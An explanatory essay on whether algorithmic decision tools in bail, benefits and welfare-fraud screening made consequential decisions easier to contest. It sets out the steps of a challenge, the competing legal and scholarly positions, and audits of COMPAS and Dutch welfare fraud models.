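# Did algorithmic decision tools make consequential decisions easier to contest?

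## What it takes to challenge a decision

Algorithmic decision tools are formulas, scores and software systems that make decisions about people or advise the officials who make them. Courts, child welfare agencies and benefits offices have adopted many of them since the 2000s for decisions about bail, sentences, family investigations, care budgets and debts. Supporters expected a written formula to be easier to audit and appeal than an official's judgment. Critics expected secrecy and automation to make decisions harder to challenge, and expected officials who departed from a score not to explain why. Judging between these views requires knowing what a person needs in order to challenge a decision, and how well people could do so before the tools arrived.

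### The tools

Point scales for bail and sentencing add up facts such as past convictions and missed court dates. The total is a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to have a particular outcome, such as a new arrest. These scores are only advisory. In Harris County, Texas, pretrial staff used a point scale to recommend whom to release without upfront payment, and the officials who set bail rejected those recommendations 66 percent of the time, according to findings in *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2018), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Models that screen reports of child maltreatment are also advisory. They estimate a family's risk from government records, and a staff member decides whether to investigate.

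Formulas that set care budgets turn an assessor's answers about a disabled or elderly person into hours of help or a sum of money. The result is usually the decision itself, because the caseworker has little or no power to change it. Agencies also use data matching to compare records from different sources, such as benefit claims and tax returns, and treat a mismatch as a sign of overpayment or fraud. A mismatch is only advisory if an investigator looks into it, but it settles the decision if the agency's system sends out a debt notice that no one has checked.

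Disputes over algorithmic decision tools can last for years. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a collection of such disputes, records seven years for Arkansas's home-care formula, eight for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and more than fourteen for Idaho's budget formula.

An advisory tool gives the affected person two things to contest, the score and the official's use of it, even though it may look like the milder case. An official can misuse a sound prediction or make up for a bad one, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out.

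### The steps of a challenge

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, test its basis, have it reviewed and get it corrected. The person has to, in order, know about the decision, know its grounds, get evidence that bears on those grounds, find a forum with power to review the decision, have a standard to argue from, and obtain a remedy.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes the last five as a pipeline that can fail at five points: opacity, explanation without evidence, evidence without a forum, a forum without standards, and standards without remedies. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, put notice before all of these, because people need to know that an agency has decided their case and that an automated process had a part in it. Little in the list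 is specific to software. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, drew up a similar list from Australian administrative law, which developed to control human officials.

In an invented case, Ana Ruiz has multiple sclerosis and receives 40 hours of home care a week. The law entitles her to medically necessary care. Her state then introduces a formula to set her hours. A visiting nurse ticks "sometimes needs help getting out of bed" when Ruiz always needs it, and the formula gives her 28 hours. That tick is the only error, and anyone who compared the form with her doctor's notes would find it. Her challenge could still fail if just one step in the process didn't work.

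- **Notice.** The agency tells the care company about the cut and does not tell Ruiz. She finds out when her aide starts leaving early, and by then the deadline for an appeal has passed.
- **Grounds.** A letter comes, but the agency writes only that her "assessed needs have changed". Ruiz guesses that the trouble is her income and sends in bank statements.
- **Evidence.** The agency explains that she scored 61 points and that 40 hours takes 75. The explanation is true, and useless to her, because nobody will show her the nurse's answers.
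- **Forum.** She gets the form and spots the tick. The only place to take it is a helpline whose staff can log a complaint but cannot change anyone's hours.
- **Standard.** She gets a hearing, where the officer asks only whether the agency ran the formula correctly. It did.
- **Remedy.** She wins, and the officer orders a correction, but nobody updates the record that feeds the formula. Her hours stay at 28.

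When a hearing applies the wrong standard, the failure is easy to miss because the hearing looks fair from outside. Landau and colleagues say that if the legal standard is medical necessity, the person must be able to prove it with relevant facts that the tool leaves out, as well as with the factors it includes.

A challenge must get through six steps in sequence, so even small failure rates compound. If each step worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 53 percent of well-founded challenges would get through (0.9 to the sixth power). At 80 percent, about 26 percent would. These numbers are illustrative, and real steps are not independent, since a person with a good lawyer does better at all of them. But compounding may be why an agency can repair one step, often the explanation, and see little change in who wins. Many people also drop out for reasons unrelated to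 the tool. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists cost, time and ignorance of one's legal rights among the barriers to going to court.

In a Houston court case, teachers lacked the evidence they needed to challenge the statistical scores that the school district used to evaluate them and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The vendor considered its method a trade secret and would not release it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) recounts the court's reasoning that teachers needed to be able to replicate a score to find out whether it contained a mistake, and that they could not do so without the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions.

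### Auditing, explaining and contesting

An audit examines how a tool, or a group of officials, decides across many cases. An explanation is the decider's own account of the reasons for one decision. To contest a decision is to argue that it was wrong and get someone to change it. All three are called transparency, but any one can exist without the others.

Stewart distinguishes explaining a decision from contesting it by who controls the inquiry. The organization chooses what goes into an explanation, which succeeds if the recipient understands it. When the affected person contests a decision, she chooses what to probe, and the aim is to find out whether the decision was correct. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 may fully understand why the decision went against her, but she still cannot verify the number, try other inputs or compare herself with similar people.

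Auditing and contesting differ in what they examine and who has the burden of proof. Huang and Grote observe that developers and agencies have to show that a tool is reliable overall, and that experts do this from its track record. In a single case, the layperson affected by the decision must find the error. If an audit showed that the formula set the right hours for 95 percent of clients, that would be useful, but it would not show whether Ruiz was among the other 5 percent. Winning her appeal would also reveal little about other clients' hours. Lyons and colleagues note that reviews of individual decisions can miss a built-in bias, and that an audit is better suited to finding it. If the formula itself were at fault, everyone it affected would need a change to the tool or rule, and an appeal that fixed only Ruiz's hours would not provide that.

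Audits and appeals can inform each other. Appeals sometimes expose a general fault in a system, and Landau and colleagues advise agencies to treat a high rate of challenges as a sign that the system may need redesign. But evidence that decisions are easier to audit is only weak evidence that they are easier to appeal, and vice versa.

Contesting a decision also differs from recourse, the computer scientists' term for changing oneself to get a better decision. Recourse usually relies on a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the result, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. Advice on recourse treats the last decision as correct and aims to change the next one, whereas a person who contests a decision believes it was a mistake. According to Huang and Grote, the two also require different facts. Advice on recourse has to concern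 things a person can change, while a challenge often depends on things she cannot change, such as race or age, that the decider should not have used. An institution that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can therefore give helpful-sounding advice while withholding the one that would support a complaint. Recourse makes almost no sense for benefits, since Ruiz would have to get sicker to get a better decision.

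### Enough to reopen, enough to reverse

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the information a challenger presents. It meets the triggering standard if it is enough to start a review, but it meets the overturn standard only if it is enough to reverse the decision. If Ruiz learns that a neighbor in the same condition still gets 40 hours, that ought to trigger a review. It does not prove that her own 28 hours are wrong, because the neighbor's figure might be the mistake.

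Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would meet the higher standard. In their model, a tool estimates a probability from the facts on file, and the decision depends on whether that estimate exceeds a threshold. The decision can be wrong in two senses. It is epistemically wrong if the true probability, given the person's true features, falls on the other side of the threshold. It is normatively wrong if it gets the thing the decider cares about wrong, as when a school fails a student for cheating when she did not cheat. A decider who relies on probabilities will sometimes make normative errors even with perfect data and a perfect model.

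On this account, standard explanation techniques meet the triggering standard at most. Suppose an explanation reveals that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. This odd result suggests that the model errs somewhere among cases like hers, but the decision to refuse her may still have been right. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that do justify reversal: false information on file that would change the result once corrected, neglected facts that override the prediction, and conflicting predictions from other equally well-supported models. The wrong tick on Ruiz's form is evidence of the first kind if correcting it raises her score to 75.

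Under their scheme, we should expect people to find risk scores harder to overturn than debts or care budgets, even where the agencies are equally open. A debt is already either right or wrong when the agency raises it, so a payslip can prove the agency wrong. A risk score is a prediction, and a defendant in jail cannot show that he would have come back to court if released. He can challenge the inputs or the model, but detention prevents him from getting the most decisive sort of evidence.

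### The human baseline

The comparison that matters is with officials who work unaided. In the United States the formal standard comes from due process, the constitutional duty to give fair notice and a fair hearing before taking liberty, property or benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents whose welfare payments officials had stopped or were about to stop. The city gave seven days' notice with reasons and let recipients send a written statement to a senior official, but they could not appear before that official. The Court found this inadequate. Before it ends welfare payments, an agency must:

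- give timely notice that details its reasons;
- let the recipient present her case in person and confront adverse witnesses;
- let her bring a lawyer, though it need not supply one;
- leave the decision to an impartial official who took no part in the original determination;
- decide only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state its reasons and the evidence it relied on.

The majority reasoned that a person wrongly cut off by the agency may have nothing to live on while she waits. Justice Black, in dissent, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it did not owe.

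Six years later the Court declined to extend the rule. *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), concerned a man who lost disability benefits after a state agency reviewed his medical condition. The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of wrongly taking it away under existing procedures, and the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, the decision relied mostly on doctors' reports, and the claimant could see his file and respond in writing. So the agency could stop payments before holding a hearing, even though a decision after a hearing took more than a year.

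In *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court measured the risk of error over the general run of cases, not the rare exceptions. An agency with an accurate formula could use that reasoning to argue for fewer hearings. The parties also cited very different reversal rates, from 3.3 percent overall to 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions. The Court treated neither as decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. Such figures can mislead, because a low overall rate is equally consistent with a program that makes few mistakes and one in which few people appeal. In *Goldberg*, the Court had quoted the remark that an appeal takes "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have".

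Practice often fell far below even the *Mathews* standard. Texas law required an individual assessment of everyone facing bail. According to the Fifth Circuit, hearings in Harris County often lasted seconds, officials told arrestees not to speak, and about 90 percent of the time they required upfront payment of the amount on a preset schedule. Judges who reviewed the amounts afterward changed them or granted release without upfront payment in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The Fifth Circuit found the process unconstitutional but would not require written reasons, because it did not want to demand 50,000 opinions a year. Smith (2026), in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, presents Harris County as typical: bail hearings commonly take one to five minutes, and judges rule orally and briefly and almost never give written reasons. In the federal courts, people seldom appeal detention rulings.

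Discretion makes a decision even harder to challenge. Texas officials had to consider several factors, including the charge, the defendant's ability to pay and the safety of the community, but a defendant who thought the charge had counted for too much had no stated weight to challenge. The county's point scale gave signs of poverty, such as not owning a car, the same points as a prior offense, and the trial judge could criticize that choice because it was written down. Courts also defer to agencies. Under the disability statute in *Mathews*, a judge must accept the agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, even if the judge would have found otherwise.

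An official's decision has one advantage for the person challenging it, which is that a lawyer can question the official under oath. Stewart notes that no one can cross-examine an algorithm, but also that exact scores allow exact tests that human judgment rarely permits. Ruiz could settle her case in a minute by rerunning the formula with the right box ticked, if the agency has kept the version it used and will let her try.

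## Three answers and where they disagree

The strongest argument that decision tools make decisions easier to challenge centers on rerunning a formula with one answer changed, as Ruiz would like to do. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that whoever builds a tool has to write down choices that an official would keep in her head, and that outsiders can then test those choices. Critics such as the law professor Danielle Citron reply that agencies have tended to use tools in ways that leave nobody able to explain a decision or take responsibility for it. A third group, the proceduralists, think the tool matters less than the records, hearings and powers to correct decisions that surround it.

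The dispute is mostly about what agencies will do with a tool once they have it. Nobody involved believes that buying one is enough to make decisions contestable.

### Choices that someone had to write down

Kleinberg and colleagues start from the premise that it is hard to prove that a person discriminated. A manager who turned down a woman may say he was looking for "good workers", which could mean almost anything, and he may not know his real reason. The psychologists Latané and Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger when others were around. They asked their subjects about this in every way they could think of, but the subjects always denied that the others had influenced them.

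Statistics only partly fill the gap. In one experiment, résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names. That is good evidence that employers discriminate, but it doesn't prove that any particular employer did. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a death-row prisoner's challenge based on statistics about race and capital punishment because they did not prove discrimination in his own case.

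Software that learns from data leaves more to examine. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which takes one person's details and returns a prediction, from the trainer, which produces the screener from records of past cases. Before the trainer can run, someone must specify the outcome to predict, the inputs to consider and the past cases to use. A police department that picks arrests as the outcome will rank recruits differently from one that picks rapport with the community, and a rejected recruit can ask why the department picked arrests. If a firm says it chose attendance because it values attendance most, years of performance reviews and promotions may contradict that claim.

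The paper concedes that reading a program's code does not reveal what the program will do, and that one has to run it to find out. The transparency it describes therefore comes from experiment, and by its account a defendant who obtained only the source code would not have gained much.

An invented case shows the kind of experiment they mean. A county's tool predicts whether a defendant will miss court, and the trainer has produced this screener:

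z = −2.0 + 0.8 × (missed court dates) + 0.3 × (convictions) + 0.5 (if under 25)

probability of missing court = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Daniel Reyes is 22 and has one conviction, and his file lists two missed court dates. This gives a z of 0.4 and a probability of 60 percent, and the tool recommends detention above 50 percent. Reyes says he was in another county's jail on one of those dates. His lawyer rescores the file with one missed date, which lowers z to −0.4 and the probability to 40 percent, and the tool recommends release. In about a minute, the lawyer learns that the disputed entry determines the recommendation.

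Reyes still needs the jail's records to prove the entry wrong. The rerun also keeps the weight of 0.8, and he would need the training data to dispute that. Changing his race on the file would not change the score, since race is not an input. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a tool that excludes race may still use a correlated proxy, and in a tool with more inputs, his neighborhood might be one. The judge may also have detained him for a reason unrelated to the score.

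Evidence access is the ability to make checks like these: to verify a tool's inputs, compare similar cases or test how changed inputs alter the result. Kleinberg and colleagues do not expect organizations to provide it voluntarily. They want the law to require that:

- the organization store every component of the tool, including the chosen outcome, the candidate inputs and the training data;
- it make them available for examination and experiment, at the very least to opponents in a lawsuit;
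- outsiders be able to run the screener on single files and whole populations, and to train their own version from the same materials. If theirs predicts much better, the maker probably cut corners or hid something.

With proper regulation, they add, outsiders could also see each override, where an official departs from the tool's recommendation. But the override would bring back the ambiguity of human judgment. Without safeguards, they think discrimination could become even harder to detect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, attach the same condition to their claim.

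Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity* notes that they expect resistance over storage costs and proprietary information. They cite the Dodd-Frank Act as a precedent on cost, since it made financial firms keep a record of every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market. They also limit the argument to tools that stay fixed long enough to inspect. A system that retrains constantly may leave no copy of the version that made a given decision.

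The argument is about proving discrimination, largely in lawsuits with lawyers and experts, whereas Ruiz has a wrongly ticked box on a form and a deadline. It also overstates the difference between auditing software and auditing human deciders. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a statistical method for detecting unjustified gaps between similarly qualified groups, whether a person or a program made the decisions. An auditor could use it to study all the judges in a courthouse without knowing what any of them was thinking. The advantage unique to software is that it can rerun a single file, which is also what would most help someone with an appeal.

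### Reasons that go missing

In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) begins with two protections in American administrative law. An agency owes a person notice and a hearing when it decides her case, and it generally has to let the public comment when it makes a rule for everyone. Citron argues that automated benefits systems decide cases and make rules at the same time but provide neither protection, because programmers change rules when they turn them into code.

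Federal food stamp law, for example, limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer who codes the three-month limit without the exceptions has in effect made a new rule that no official approved and no claimant can look up.

Colorado's benefits system went wrong in this way after its launch in September 2004. It issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect eligibility decisions and benefit amounts, many of which Citron attributes to mistranslated rules. The state's food stamp error rate rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. The system also lacked an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Even after years of repairs, people who lost benefits could not readily tell whether the system had used incorrect facts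 about them or incorrect rules.

The error rates show that decisions got worse. The missing audit trail made them harder to challenge, and it would have done so even in a system that made fewer mistakes. Citron suspects that a less catastrophic failure might have stayed hidden. That is plausible, but it also means that known disasters are a poor guide to how often tools fail.

Citron thinks a hearing may not help, because hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. An expert on the system could rebut that presumption, but a court applying the *Mathews* balance would probably refuse to require one because of the expense. Suppose an expert charges $60,000 to work out why a system rejects a certain kind of claim, and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. Her case alone cannot justify the fee. If the same fault affects 5,000 people, $15 million is at stake and the fee is small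 by comparison. *Mathews* directs courts to consider the general run of cases, so a judge could in principle count all 5,000, but the expert would first be needed to show that those cases share a fault.

Colorado's system had kept no record of the reasons for its decisions. *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (Wexler, 2017) instead examines vendor secrecy in criminal cases, where a company knows how its tool works but refuses to disclose it, usually by claiming a trade secret. Martell Chubbs, a defendant in a California death penalty case, asked for the source code of a program that linked him to DNA from a crime scene. The trial court ordered the developer to disclose the code under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and how they may use it. An appeals court struck down the disclosure order in 2015 (*Trade Secrets and the Criminal Justice System*, Fordham IPLJ, 2019).

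Courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have also refused to give defendants the source code of forensic software, according to the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*. *Rebecca Wexler on IP in Criminal* (2017), a law professor's summary of the article, notes that about two-thirds of the states have written a trade secret privilege into their evidence law.

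Wexler would end the privilege in criminal proceedings. She argues that it has no good historical basis, harms defendants and gives vendors more protection than trade secret law does. In passages that Boing Boing (2018) quotes, she adds that it invites vendors to claim too much and that protective orders protect their interests well enough. Developers answer that disclosure could cost them revenue. In Chubbs's case, though, the trial court had offered a protective order, the compromise that Wexler recommends.

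Disclosing the inputs would not always be enough, either. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that evaluators answer one question on the New York parole version of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, with their own opinion of whether a prisoner has "notable disciplinary issues".

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, is more concerned with responsibility. In *Automating Inequality* (2018) she describes how Indiana hired contractors to automate its welfare applications. Families had previously dealt with a caseworker who knew their file. Now call-center staff took whichever task came next, and nobody was in charge of a case. When a document went missing, a family could get a letter that accused it of failing to cooperate but didn't specify what was missing. Eubanks sees this as a new form of an old habit of policing and deterring the poor, in which technology hides a political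 choice. But her evidence is as much about reorganizing an office as about any formula, and taking away caseworkers would make decisions harder to challenge even without new software.

Governments often respond to such worries by requiring that a person oversee the tool. Spatola (2026) describes this as the default safeguard in current American policy in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that it does harm. He surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies are also written as if people could, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools without fixing them.

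Human oversight also lets vendors and agencies blame the overseer when a decision goes wrong. Courts, too, can assume that oversight works. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed sentencing judges to consult a proprietary score partly because they remained free to disregard it. Oversight can fail partly for practical reasons. Hindi (2025) reports Green as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

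He proposes to move the burden to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

### The procedure around the tool

To a proceduralist, the same formula can be easy to contest in one agency and impossible in another, depending on whether the agency keeps records, tells people what it did and gives someone the power to change the result.

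Some proceduralists want individuals to have a legal right to contest algorithmic decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, gives people that right for certain automated decisions, along with rights to notice and access. American proposals have leaned toward audits and assessments of a tool's likely effects. Supporters of an individual right reply that audits miss errors like the tick on Ruiz's form, which the person affected is better placed to notice. But they think the right is worth little unless a legislature also settles who hears the challenge, by what standard, and who bears the loss until it is decided.

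Two existing American schemes differ on who bears that loss during a dispute. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who disputes a charge can withhold the disputed amount while the company investigates. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform that receives a copyright complaint usually takes the material down first, and the person who posted it has to object to get it back. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* reached different answers to much the same question. Both schemes handle very large numbers of disputes, which is some evidence that a right to contest can remain workable when many people use it.

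Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, work on a different part of the problem. They argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold a decider to account. They look first for procedural regularity, meaning that the agency fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. Cryptography can prove this without revealing the rule:

1. Before it decides any cases, the agency publishes a commitment, a string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about the rule inside, and the agency cannot swap the contents later.
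2. With each decision, the agency issues a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can use this to verify that the committed rule, given this person's data, produces this result, without learning what the rule is.
3. If a dispute arises, a court or oversight body can order the agency to open the envelope and examine the rule.

An agency could then show that it treated people consistently without revealing a vendor's secrets. This would be useful, especially where people suspect officials of changing the rules for favored applicants. It would do little for Chubbs, who wanted to know whether the program worked well. Ruiz would get a valid proof that her form leads to 28 hours, but the form would still contain the wrong tick.

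In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) propose building a way to challenge the output into the software itself. They think an explanation leaves its reader too passive. A contestable tool would let the professional using it see how it handled a case, disagree with it and correct it while working. Their example is lawyers using software that sorts documents for litigation. A caseworker with a similar tool might have caught Ruiz's tick before any letter went out. But staff would hold the power to contest, so Ruiz would depend on the caseworker having the time and inclination to use it.

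The critics are closer to this position than their tone suggests. Citron proposes a form of quality control in which officials investigate the system itself, to do some of what hearings no longer can. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that regulators should test scoring systems and that individuals should have a meaningful chance to challenge their scores.

### The hardest objections

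Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge an obvious objection to their view, which is that agencies often cannot or will not hand over what a rerun requires. Many agencies lack the staff to build a tool, so they buy one from a company that keeps its workings secret. The company can then charge high prices for updates, so an agency short of money may go on making what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions", based on data that no longer match present conditions.

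Kleinberg and colleagues treat these as failures of purchasing and regulation, which governments can fix, whereas no law could make a judge store her reasoning in a form that others can rerun. This comparison seems right about what is possible but is less persuasive as a forecast, because an agency that adopts a tool to save money has little reason to pay for the safeguards.

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that someone specified what the tool should do. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed state agencies that are experimenting with AI for benefits, including one that claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If so, a claimant looking for the written choices that Kleinberg and colleagues want to examine may not find them. Outsiders could still run such a system on test cases.

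The critics have to explain why software is worse than the hurried bail officials of Harris County. Citron can point to scale. A careless official harms the people who come before her, while a programmer who drops an exception changes the rule for everyone in the state. Scale is a good reason to think software can do more harm, but it doesn't clearly make decisions harder to contest, because an error common to thousands of cases may be easier to prove than thousands of separate ones, provided that someone can compare the cases.

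The critics don't need to defend unaided officials, either. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) reject denying agencies technology, and ask them to adopt tools only when doing so strengthens the grounds of their legitimacy. Wexler criticizes a rule of evidence, which legislatures could repeal without changing any software. On this reading, the critics object to tools as agencies have bought and run them, and better purchasing and better law could in principle answer the objection.

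Green's argument is awkward for the proceduralists, because human review of a contested decision looks like one more safeguard that could legitimize a bad tool. Their best reply is that an appeal differs from routine oversight because an appellant has a specific complaint and a motive to prove it, whereas an overseer looks through many cases with no particular reason to doubt any of them. The appellant therefore does the searching that a hurried reviewer would skip.

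This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes that people appeal and that a successful appeal helps others with the same problem. An agency can quietly pay everyone who complains and leave the formula unchanged. System-wide correction, a change to the tool or rule that fixes an error for everyone affected, may need its own procedure.

### What the evidence would have to settle

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a hearing is worth to someone who would lose anyway. Most of it is about how agencies, courts and affected people behave, and evidence about that behavior can favor one side.

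- Do audits happen, and does anyone change the tool because of them? Kleinberg and colleagues need both. If no outsider ever opens the stored training data, their argument stays true in principle and helps nobody.
- Can the affected person get the evidence? Wexler's criticism would lose much of its force if defendants and claimants could routinely see their inputs and rerun their scores. If vendors and agencies refuse and courts let them, the main advantage of software over a human decider exists only on paper.
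- Do overrides correct errors? Green's case weakens if officials depart from a score mostly when the score is wrong. Records of judges who were free to reject a recommendation can test this. If their departures make decisions no better, Green is right to distrust the safeguard.
- Do appeals work, and do their results spread? A high success rate could mean that the procedure is good or that the tool is terrible. The proceduralists also need agencies to correct the same error for people who never appealed.
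- Do legal rights alter any of this? If people with a right to an explanation or to human review rarely use it, or win no more often than people without one, then the right has mostly given the agency another form to fill in. If the right gets people evidence and a reviewer who can reverse the decision, the proceduralists have their best support.

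## Can outsiders audit the tools, and do audits change them?

Outsiders have audited many decision tools, though almost never with the access that Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to guarantee. They have mostly relied on records that public bodies had to release. After the audits, some agencies dropped their tools, one promised to change how it picks cases, and others kept tools that the audits had found to treat groups differently.

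### COMPAS and two tests of fairness

The best-known audit is still *Machine Bias*, which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published in May 2016. It examined COMPAS, whose maker, Northpointe, would not disclose how it calculated the scores. Broward County, Florida, scored people after their arrest, and the reporters used the state's public records law to get two years of scores from the sheriff. They then searched criminal records to find out which of these defendants were arrested again within two years.

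ProPublica found that about 60 percent of people with higher-risk scores went on to commit new crimes, and that this rate was the same for Black and white defendants. But the tool's errors differed by race. The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher-risk score, was 44.9 percent for Black defendants and 23.5 percent for white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, 47.7 percent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28.0 percent of Black defendants.

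Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, replied that COMPAS was equally predictive for both races. Equal predictiveness is closely related to calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. In its summary, *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose a tool sorts two groups of 100 people into high and low risk, and 40 people in Group A and 32 in Group B are later arrested again.

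| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 50 | 30 |
| High risk, new arrest | 30 (60% of high risk) | 18 (60% of high risk) |
| Low risk | 50 | 70 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 10 (20% of low risk) | 14 (20% of low risk) |
| No new arrest | 60 | 68 |
| No new arrest, but high risk | 20 (33% of no new arrest) | 12 (18% of no new arrest) |

In both groups, people labeled high-risk have a 60 percent chance of arrest and people labeled low-risk have a 20 percent chance, so the tool passes Northpointe's test. But among people who are not arrested, those in Group A are almost twice as likely as those in Group B to have been labeled high-risk, so the tool fails ProPublica's test.

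The conflict follows from counting. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, FNR the share of those people whom the tool rated low risk, and PPV the share of high-risk people who have a new arrest. The tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

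FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

When groups have different arrest rates, a tool that correctly flags some future arrests but also raises false alarms cannot pass both tests. If the people it flags are equally likely to be arrested in every group, then its false positive rate, its false negative rate, or both must differ between groups. The same would be true of a judge who sorted people into high and low risk.

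A judge has reason to care about Northpointe's test because she wants a "7" to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about ProPublica's. Calculation alone cannot establish which test matters more, and both tests use arrests as a measure of crime. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score that predicted arrests equally well across racial groups would not necessarily predict crime equally well.

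ProPublica also released its data, which let other people check the audit. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how the reporters had applied the two-year cutoff, which left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It barely changes the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to extend the analysis to Hispanic defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact on them too.

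So outsiders could audit the tool without its formula, but secrecy limited what they could learn. Northpointe gave the reporters only the basics of the formula, and ProPublica could not tell which inputs produced the gap. Race was not among the 137 questions behind the company's scores, but they did cover matters such as whether a parent had been to prison. Two years later the company, by then called equivant, complained in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that academics had wrongly described the risk score as using all 137 inputs, when most of them measure a person's needs and do not enter the prediction. The correction may well be fair, but outsiders would be less likely to make such mistakes if the company published the formula.

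The audit did not change the COMPAS formula. The company conceded nothing about bias, and agencies in several states kept using the score. The audit's most concrete effect on a court came two months after the article, when the judges in *State v. Loomis* required a written warning with each COMPAS score, including a notice that some studies have raised questions about whether the score disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

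### Welfare fraud scores in Europe

European welfare agencies use scores to choose whose benefits to investigate. The agencies usually own these tools or control the data, so campaigners and journalists have been able to request more than ProPublica could, though they have not always received it.

The Dutch government's SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records from several agencies and flagged people for fraud investigation, mostly in poor neighborhoods. Civil rights groups sued. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then evade them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges said they could not verify the state's account of how SyRI worked, and noted that people were not automatically told they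 had been flagged. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

Nobody outside the state ever audited SyRI, and it failed in court because nobody could. The court in The Hague held this secrecy against the government, whereas American courts that protected the source code of forensic software left the defendant at a disadvantage. The ruling did not end the policy behind SyRI. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which opponents call "Super SyRI", that allows public bodies to pool data against fraud and crime.

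Rotterdam used its own model to rank roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud or error. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and eventually the model itself through freedom of information requests. The city also accidentally included the training data in files meant only to summarize it. With the code, model and data, the reporters could change one fact about a person and recalculate the score, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. Their investigation with *WIRED*, published in March 2023, found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score.

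Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's own court of audit warned that the results could be biased. The journalists' audit was far more detailed, but the earlier one led to the suspension, probably because the city was used to answering to the court.

Amsterdam tried to avoid the same trouble with Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications. According to the city's entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, the model used 15 data points to label an application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. The city tested the model for bias, found some, and revised it before piloting it on live applications from April to July 2023. The city scrapped the system, which still had some biases, including one against women, according to a summary on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website of an investigation by MIT Technology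 Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

Reporters used a records request to get several versions of the Smart Check model and data on real applicants, which their article calls "unprecedented access". The city's own audit of Smart Check is the clearest case in Europe of an audit that led an agency to drop a tool. Unlike most agencies, the city had set out to learn whether its tool was fair, did not yet depend on it, and was working in a country where the childcare benefits scandal had made the risks hard to ignore.

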